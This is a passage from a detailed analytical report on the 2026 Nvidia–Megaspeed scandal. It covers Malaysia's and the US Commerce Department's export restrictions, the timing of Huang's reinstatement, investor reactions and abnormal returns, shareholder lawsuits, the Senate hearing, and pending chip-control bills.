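Malaysia may do more than Washington to put those servers out of use. Its investment agency will advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Although this is only advice, an operator that depends on the government for approvals has good reason to follow it. Megaspeed had already lost its largest landlord, and without space, electricity and cooling it would earn nothing from its billions of dollars'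 worth of servers.

Selling them would also be difficult. The five-country rule requires a licence to transfer advanced chips to a new user within Malaysia, unless the recipient is American-owned. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit to export high-performance American chips, 蕃新聞 reports. The Entity List does not by itself stop Megaspeed from selling a server to an unlisted buyer, because it mainly restricts what a listed company may receive. Megaspeed's easiest lawful way to recover its money may therefore be to sell to an American cloud company in Malaysia.

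These restrictions could also make diversion more tempting, because a company that cannot house, repair or easily sell its servers has more reason to accept a high offer from a smuggler. There is no evidence that Megaspeed has done so, and it denies wrongdoing. Still, the risk means officials need to know where the existing machines are, and the listing does not provide that information. Nvidia will also lose one possible way of tracking the machines if it stops replacing parts.

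### The timing on 23 November

Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's reinstatement that Monday morning, but the exact time is unclear. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* uses a Reuters photograph labelled "NVIDIA-CEO" whose file name gives the time as 12:30 p.m. in New York. That is consistent with news organisations covering his return around midday, but it does not date the announcement.

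Semafor was the first to report the listing, according to Faisal. Its story probably appeared before BIS filed the rule, because its web address describes the addition as still to come. In the address of TechCrunch's story, Megaspeed "appears headed" for a blacklist. The source list of Techkoll's *USA svartlistar Megaspeed efter veckors dragkamp i administrationen* (2026) dates both stories 23 November but gives no times, so it is unclear whether Semafor published before or after Nvidia's announcement.

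The rule became public at 4:15 p.m., 15 minutes after the New York stock market closed, and Revell's story followed at 4:57 p.m. The filing time may not be significant, since the Federal Register often posts late additions at 4:15, but officials could still have chosen the day.

Nvidia's announcement is very unlikely to have prompted the decision to blacklist Megaspeed. The committee had to vote, and BIS had to draft the rule, have an official sign it and send it to the Federal Register, which would be hard to do between a morning announcement and an afternoon filing. Commerce had probably decided on the listing before the board's decision became public.

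The two decisions could still have been coordinated. Trump and his officials had spent the weekend working for Huang's return, and blacklisting his former girlfriend's old company on the same day made it easier to say they were taking the security concerns seriously. But Commerce also had other reasons to act that week, because a Senate bill had added pressure for a decision and Trump's summits in Asia were over. No published document or named witness links their timing. The date of the committee's vote and the time BIS sent its rule to the Federal Register would show how far the listing had advanced before the board met on Sunday night.

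## How investors reacted

Nvidia's shares fell 11% in the four trading days after Jensen Huang's apology, lost almost 23% the following week, and rose 31.5% on the day the board reinstated him. Investors reacted far more to who was running the company than to Megaspeed, which had accounted for little of Nvidia's revenue. But AI shares were very volatile in November, so the price moves are a poor measure of what Huang is worth to Nvidia.

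### The price moves

| Trading days | News | Nvidia's shares | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | First session after the board announced its investigation | −4.27%, to $178.67 | About −$190 billion |
| 10 November | Independent directors hired Joon H. Kim | −5.47%, to $168.89 | About −$235 billion |
| 11 November | Board accepted Huang's resignation but had not announced it | +2.9%, to $173.73 | About +$115 billion |
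| 12 November | Nvidia announced the resignation | −4.34%, to $166.19 | About −$180 billion |
| 16 to 20 November | Quarterly results; board ruled out Huang's return | Nearly −23% | About −$900 billion |
| 23 November | Board reinstated Huang | +31.48% | Nearly +$1 trillion |

The prices up to 12 November come from a shareholder complaint summarised by Levine (2026) in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*. The later moves are from the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The first four changes in market value are based on an estimate of about 24 billion shares. This is Nvidia's earnings last quarter, which Barua puts at more than $65 billion, divided by the earnings per share of $2.70 given in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103%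 YoY* (2026).

The effect of the first reports is hard to isolate because the midterm elections came within days of the New York Times story about Alice Huang, published on 29 October. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell about 5%, led by chip shares, as investors considered what the Democrats' victories would mean for AI (Compton 2026, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*).

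Nvidia's losses after Jensen Huang's resignation narrowed considerably by the close. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the stock opened more than 14% down on 12 November, that many investors saw the lower price as a bargain, and that others were satisfied with Colette Kress as interim chief executive. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the week's loss at about $800 billion during trading. By the close it was about $490 billion.

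### Separating Nvidia from the market

An abnormal return is a share's actual return minus the return that its usual relation to the market would predict. Beta measures that relation: a share with a beta of 2 tends to move 2% when the market moves 1%. Leaving out the share's small average daily gain, the calculation is:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

The examples below assume a beta of 2 against the S&P 500, a plausible value for a chip company whose shares swing much more than the market.

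Nvidia fell 4.34% on 12 November, the day of the resignation. The Associated Press counted seven losing days in a row for the S&P 500 up to 20 November, so the index also fell that day. If it lost 1%, the formula predicts a 2% fall for Nvidia, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.3%. An index fall of about 2.2% would explain the whole decline. Nvidia's abnormal loss that day was therefore less than 4.34%, and possibly much less.

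The reinstatement had a far larger effect. The S&P 500 rose 4.73% that day, and an index of semiconductor shares gained 14%, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

| Comparison for 23 November | Assumed beta | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.5 | +7.1% | +24.4% |
| S&P 500 | 2 | +9.5% | +22.0% |
| S&P 500 | 2.5 | +11.8% | +19.7% |
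| Semiconductor index | 1 | +14.0% | +17.5% |

If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the market (a beta of 2), about $700 billion of its nearly $1 trillion gain was specific to the company. That estimate may be too low, because Huang's return also lifted the market used for comparison. Nvidia alone accounted for almost half of the more than $2 trillion that Nasdaq-100 companies gained. However, the Associated Press noted that share futures were already pointing to a recovery before the board's announcement.

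The same method does not work for 17 November, because the next day's abnormal return would combine investors' reactions to several announcements. After the market closed on the 17th, Nvidia reported that revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter. It also forecast a lower gross margin, raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion and announced an agreement to buy the AI company Hugging Face. On the earnings call, the board's chair ruled out Huang's return.

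Share prices from the rest of that week can't isolate the effect of the governance news either. AI shares were falling on worries that their boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), and new American limits on chips for Southeast Asia took effect on 19 November. The S&P 500 lost about 8.5% over the week, judging by the Associated Press' statement that it recovered just over half of the loss on 23 November. With a beta of 2, Nvidia would be expected to fall 17%, which is most of its actual fall.

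### The risk of losing Huang

*Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) treats the gain after Huang's reinstatement as the value investors place on him. That figure is too high because it includes the market's recovery. It is also hard to reconcile with the 4% fall in Nvidia's shares when he resigned, which should have been much larger if his presence is worth a fifth or more of the company.

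By 12 November, after two days of heavy losses, investors may have partly expected Huang to leave. They may also have expected him to come back, until the board ruled out his return five days later. His reinstatement came with the government's assurance that he posed no national security risk, so the shares may have gained from lower political risk as well as from his return.

The shares fell nearly 23% and then rebounded 31.5%, which left them only about 1% above their price on 13 November, the day after Nvidia announced that Huang had gone. They had not regained what they lost in the first week of the scandal.

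Still, several fund managers thought his departure mattered a great deal. Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Huang was "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade", but warned that investors still had to see how everything else turned out. Xinhua reported that Glen Smith of GDS Wealth Management said the decision removed a major uncertainty from AI shares. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, said many people had wanted Huang back but it would be "impossible to know" how far shareholders had intervened.

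Some investors had worried that without Huang, Nvidia would cut its investments in other AI companies, according to Nolan. The share price gains on 23 November fit that concern. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, rose 22.3%, and the server maker Dell rose more than 20%. Nvidia's rival AMD gained only 6.85%, perhaps because it could have won customers from a weaker Nvidia.

Others expected little lasting damage to the industry. Ajay Rajadhyaksha and Amrut Nashikkar of Barclays wrote that the recent turmoil had hurt markets badly but had not broken "the underlying cycle". They were writing about AI spending in general, and Nvidia could lose value even if that spending continued.

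### The risk of penalties and lawsuits

A fine for export violations could not by itself justify price moves this large. Even the maximum civil penalty for Megaspeed's November 2025 delivery, almost $1.6 billion, would be less than 1% of what Nvidia's shareholders lost on 9 November. Investors worried about the law more likely feared a criminal case, a long distraction for managers, or accounts they could not trust.

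The best evidence that investors priced in such a risk is from 4 December, the day after Huang's Senate hearing. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on a report that it would probably delay its quarterly filing, and another 3.5% after the market closed, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). If the company was still worth close to $4 trillion, the first fall cost shareholders about $300 billion. Some of that fall may have been a delayed reaction to the hearing.

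Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson was less alarmed once Nvidia had published its notice. He told MarketWatch that the weaknesses it described had apparently not led to any misstatement in the accounts, "which appears to remove the bigger risk". Jeremy Roberts of the advisory firm Infotech was more critical, telling Fortune that by reinstating Huang, the directors were accepting his poor judgment and the risk that he had not disclosed everything.

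### The risk of tighter export rules

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion already assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, so a stricter ban there would not reduce it, though it could end hopes of regaining the market. Limits on sales to Southeast Asia are a more direct threat, because customers there have continued to buy.

The Straits Times reported that lawmakers from both parties responded to the reinstatement by calling for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips. Huang's return may therefore have reduced one risk for shareholders but made such limits more likely. The Barclays analysts thought the AI industry's risks, including more regulation, would make construction "slower and more selective rather than derail it".

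Megaspeed's blacklisting should have mattered little by comparison, since Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. Investors had their first full trading session to react to it on 24 November.

### Shareholder lawsuits

Investors began suing on the first trading day after the board announced its inquiry. The main case, *Kistenmacher v. NVIDIA Corporation*, is a proposed class action in federal court in northern California against Nvidia and Huang. Levine reports that an amended complaint dated 13 November covers people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026.

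The plaintiff alleges that Nvidia misled investors by telling reporters that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Jensen Huang's dealings with Megaspeed were normal. He also alleges that Nvidia concealed Jensen Huang's relationships with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, and with Nvidia employees who reported to him. The claims are unproven and rely largely on press reports. The complaint quotes a report that Singapore found insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang.

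Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, a plaintiff who sues over an omission under the main American law against securities fraud has to show that it made something the company did say misleading. Huang's description of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as "normal and not unusual" is an obvious candidate, because he had by then been having an affair with one of Megaspeed's executives. But he was speaking about the companies' relationship, and Nvidia can argue that the description was accurate.

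The plaintiff must also prove that the defendants intended to deceive or were reckless, and that investors lost money because the truth came out. The market-wide selling in November will make the cause of the losses harder to prove. A 1995 law limits damages based on the average share price in the 90 days after the misleading information is corrected, so the rebound on 23 November could reduce any damages Nvidia owes.

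Levine reported in mid-November that the court had not certified a class and that Nvidia had not responded. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask Judge Charles Breyer to let them lead the case. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Have Jan. 8 Deadline to Seek Lead-Plaintiff Role* (2026) repeated this deadline on 3 December.

Steve Schnipper, another shareholder, filed a derivative suit on 18 November against Huang, Kress and current and former directors. He is suing on Nvidia's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026), Schnipper alleges misleading filings, breach of duty and waste of company assets, among other claims.

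His complaint cites Nvidia's October 2025 statement to the New York Times that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China". It contrasts Nvidia's report that it found no diversion with the view of a Commerce official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in 2024 and found it "suspicious". The contrast is weaker than it looks because the official and Nvidia's staff may have seen different things, and the complaint would need to show that Nvidia knew of the official's doubts.

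Schnipper says Huang told the board about the relationship on 8 November 2026. Huang testified that he did not disclose it to the board, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Both accounts could be right if Huang meant that he did not disclose it before the news broke. The directors could then argue that they had no chance to act sooner, which would help them but not Huang. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must normally ask the board to bring the claim first, or show why asking would be pointless.

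An investor lawsuit also alleges that directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warnings about the affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. This may be Schnipper's case or a separate one. Executives can lawfully sell shares, so the claim depends on what each seller knew at the time.

### What Nvidia has told investors

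American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. Megaspeed provided far less than that, so the lawsuits depend mainly on what Nvidia chose to say about it.

Nvidia usually files its detailed quarterly report, the 10-Q, on the day it announces its results. On 17 November it said the report would follow "in the coming weeks", according to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle* (2026). The article predicted that the company would add warnings about the investigations and lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal also reported on 17 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia. Nolan describes the investigation as a civil inquiry into whether the company's disclosures misled investors.

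Kress told a conference on 1 December that Nvidia still expected to file its quarterly report on time, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia told the SEC that it could not. The company said it had material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, meaning the controls might not prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts. It blamed senior managers for failing to "set an appropriate tone at the top" and to report relationships as company policy required.

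The board's audit committee also decided that investors could no longer rely on the auditor PwC's report on those controls, or on the favourable assessment of them in Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to 25 January. The decision does not mean that the reported revenue or profits were wrong. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting analyst, told MarketWatch that she had expected the finding but that the notice was "unusually informative".

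The notice also shows that the board's inquiry goes beyond the foreign intelligence question it announced on 8 November. According to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026), outside lawyers are examining whether Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive broke American law or company policy, and whether anyone breached export controls. They are also examining the relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro.

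Separately, Nvidia is checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with American rules, and whether they affect its accounts. It will also review its disclosures in light of the congressional hearings. The extension to its quarterly filing deadline runs until 9 December. Nvidia last missed a quarterly deadline in 2006, when a review of its share-option grants delayed the report by several weeks, put its Nasdaq listing at risk and led it to restate three years of accounts.

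## The response in Congress and the new export rules

Congress is close to passing three bills that would limit China's access to advanced chips. All three were headed for the annual defence bill months before anyone reported Jensen Huang's affair. The scandal did bring Huang before the Senate, and it probably hastened a Commerce Department rule on data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil. That rule is likely to affect more of Nvidia's business than the loss of Megaspeed did.

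### The Senate hearing

The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, questioned Huang at a public hearing on 3 December 2026. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is dated the same day. Two House committees had already interviewed him in a closed session on 1 December.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit, "and why our government let him do that", rather than his private life. Both parties were hostile to Huang, but Warren was also building a case against the Trump administration.

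Huang conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. He also said in his written testimony that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", which went further than Nvidia had when it defended its own checks in 2025. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and called identifying them "a real problem".

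Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, pressed him on companies affiliated with restricted customers. He said Nvidia was still investigating businesses linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year earlier, so it apparently enforced that ban without knowing all the businesses it was meant to cover.

Huang could not tell Senator Rounds when Nvidia had informed the Commerce Department of the ban. According to Mollman and Feldman, when Senator Ricketts asked whether he had misled Nvidia's board, Huang replied that he had not volunteered anything about his affairs and that the directors had only recently asked him directly. Ricketts said he did not believe any of it.

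In testimony about his reinstatement, Huang said President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Trump has said the board asked for assurances. Both accounts could be true, but the administration was already campaigning for Huang, so directors who relied on its offer got a less independent opinion than their announcement implied.

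### What the senators want next

After the hearing, Warren said Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would ask other committee members about referring him to the Justice Department for perjury, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). Her allegation concerns his statements about chip sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says he made clear its compliance with export law.

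A referral would only ask prosecutors to consider a case. To convict Huang of perjury, they would have to prove that he knew a statement was false, which is difficult when a witness mostly describes what he believed or says he cannot remember. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But Democrats won the Senate in November, so Warren will probably have more power over the committee from January.

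The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to use if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. He can explain why his department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. He could also produce the department's letters to Nvidia, which may be the most important documents for the company. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded them. Nvidia's defence is that it did not know of any diversion, and the letters would show what officials had told it. They would badly damage that defence if they contained a specific warning about Megaspeed rather than a routine request for records.

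### The rule on Southeast Asia and Brazil

BIS released the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It restricts where advanced chips may go and who may use them remotely.

#### Sales to the five countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced computing chips, or related software and technology, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters must report sales they make under this exemption. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It reviews licence applications case by case, so an ordinary Malaysian buyer has a much better chance of approval than Megaspeed,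 which faces a presumption of denial.

The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had already dropped in practice. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, calls the exemption for American companies a "five-country carve-out" for hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers. An American provider in Johor can therefore buy Nvidia's newest racks without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must wait for BIS approval.

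#### Renting to Chinese companies

BIS had generally not restricted rentals of computing power. It now requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

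TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the limit. Just over four GB300 racks reach it at 16-bit speed, or fewer if BIS counts their faster low-precision arithmetic. Megaspeed's $1.1 billion agreement with Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, covered 44,820 petaflops, about 60 times the limit.

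An operator can't avoid the requirement just by dividing the work between buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that are linked to share resources. The rule also covers chips that an operator first used for other customers and later switched to Chinese customers. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

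This conflicts with the terms Nvidia reportedly set for its cloud partners, which allow them to sell up to 49% of their services to Chinese companies. A partner with 10,000 H100s that rents a tenth of them to Alibaba is well within Nvidia's limit but over the government's. Nvidia will need to know how much computing power each Chinese customer uses, information that Huang told Kim was hard to get.

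The rule could also matter for past sales. Morrison Foerster says it contains "significant but contestable assertions" by BIS about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS is claiming that some of those already needed a licence, Nvidia's suppliers and customers could face legal trouble over past deals as well as a change in future business. A court might not accept that reading of the rules, which the industry had generally understood to permit rentals.

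#### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff. That is a strange way for a regulator to describe its own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for the Megaspeed delay two days before, so Commerce may have used the wording to disown a rule it had not wanted, or the Treasury may have insisted on the credit.

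Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The timing supports this, since BIS released the rule 17 days after the first New York Times story. But the problem was public long before. In June 2026, Senators Warren and Kim complained in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip Loophole* that outdated rules may have let companies headquartered in China obtain the most advanced American chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited". Officials had probably drafted much of it before the scandal gave them a reason to finish.

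### How much of Nvidia's business the rule touches

Nvidia does not publish its sales to the five countries. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, it attributed 18% of revenue, about $23.7 billion, to Singapore, based on where customers were billed. It also reported that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. Using the 18% figure would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the rule.

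Megaspeed's purchases provide a better basis for estimating the rule's effect on Nvidia. The company was the largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and its known purchases of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion made up 1.3% to 1.4% of Nvidia's revenue over two financial years. Other buyers in the region included Chinese-backed projects with tens of thousands of chips. If all the remaining non-American customers in the five countries account for 2% of Nvidia's revenue, the rule affects about $2.3 billion of sales a quarter at the company's current size. Over six months, that would equal Megaspeed's total known purchases. At 5%, the rule would affect $5.8 billion of sales a quarter, which is more than that total.

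Those percentages are assumptions, and not all of the sales are lost, because BIS can approve applications and Nvidia can send chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply. But the limit on rentals could add to the losses, because it applies worldwide and Chinese companies have been paying for large amounts of capacity abroad. Losing Megaspeed costs Nvidia only one customer's future purchases. Morgan Stanley's 2025 projection of up to $3.2 billion over a year would be about 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

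### The three bills

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets American defence policy each year, is a convenient bill to attach other legislation to because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott agreed to attach the three chip bills to this year's version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says his was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. Scott had not previously signalled support for them, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

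Both houses still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia from selling chips as advanced as its Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block any licence to sell other advanced chips there. The act also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, a provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

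The act would cost Nvidia little immediately, since the company has no lawful Blackwell sales in China to lose. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, about 2% of its revenue, and has stopped selling the H200 under licence. The larger change is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could no longer ease its treatment of Blackwell chips for China by changing its own rule until the ban ended. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows that BIS did this for some chips in January.

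The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already help verify where its chips are. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. A legal requirement would make it harder for them to refuse, and for Nvidia to exempt a valuable customer.

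Commerce's choice between tracking software and inventory monitoring matters. Tracking software would have been of limited use with Megaspeed's unopened boxes, because a server that is switched off cannot report its location. Inventory monitoring could account for such servers if someone compares serial numbers with sales records and opens the boxes.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of machines for making advanced chips, mainly those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. It would place no direct requirements on Nvidia. Negotiations softened the bill, so these companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. ASML has more at stake than Nvidia because it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Nvidia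 might benefit if its Chinese competitors find it harder to make chips.

#### What began before the affair

WBIW reported on 15 July, in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence package. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The New York Times did not publish its first story about the Huangs until 29 October.

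| Measure | Under way before 29 October? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Yes, in the Senate's defence bill in July | Leaders agreed to include it in the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Yes, lawmakers moved to add it in July | Same |
| MATCH Act | Yes, lawmakers moved to add it in July | Same |
| Five-country and remote-access rule | Probably, though no drafting date is public | In force since 19 November |
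| Ricketts's bill on Megaspeed | No | BIS listed Megaspeed before Congress acted |
| Senate hearing with Huang | No | Held on 3 December |

The affair still improved the bills' chances. Lawmakers and advocates said so in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), published the day after Nvidia's shares first fell on news of the board's investigation. Advocates have an interest in saying this, but Scott's late endorsement supports them. The affair also made it harder for Nvidia to lobby against the bills. At the end of September, the company and its rival AMD were still asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). At the hearing, Banks accused Huang of now claiming to support legislation that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting. Huang said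 he did not recall the comment.

### The dispute over tighter controls

Supporters of the bills argue that existing controls still let Chinese companies rent chips they may not buy, smugglers move chips after they leave the United States, and Chinese manufacturers buy the machines to produce their own. Warren supports all three bills for roughly the same reasons. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Banking Committee in June that export controls were important to preserving America's technological and military advantages over China (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

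The Megaspeed case supports the argument for tracking chips. Nvidia inspected the company's data centres, and American and Malaysian officials visited them, but there is still no public account of where all its chips are. Reporters learned more about one rack in Shanghai from its serial number than any of those visits has publicly established. The case gives weaker support to the ban on Blackwell sales to China, since diverting Blackwell chips would have broken the existing rules. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

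Nvidia's main objection is that it would lose markets. Huang told senators that the United States is better off if the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology", and that older chips should compete abroad when the government permits it. Britt called that position "totally unacceptable". The two sides disagree partly about whether Chinese companies without Nvidia's chips would forgo the computing power or get it from a Chinese supplier. Supporters of the MATCH Act are trying to make it less likely that a Chinese supplier could fill the gap, which would weaken Nvidia's argument if allied governments cooperate.

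The practical objections to the November rule are stronger. Before shipping a server, a hardware partner has to judge how much Chinese business the data centre will do, and the operator may change customers the next year. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to enforce the rule. Smugglers shut out of Malaysia can try an unlisted country. BIS will also have to process licence applications from thousands of miles away for buyers whose ownership may be as obscure as Megaspeed's. The government took two years to blacklist Megaspeed after opening its inquiry.

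### The responses of China and Singapore

Well before the scandal, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, published in July. That complaint is strongest against the MATCH Act, which would draw Dutch and Japanese suppliers into an American restriction, and weaker against a requirement that Nvidia know where its own chips are.

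Singapore's government has responded more cautiously, saying it was reviewing the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The American exemption is awkward for Singapore because it lets American cloud companies keep expanding there while Singapore's own companies have to apply to Washington for the same chips.
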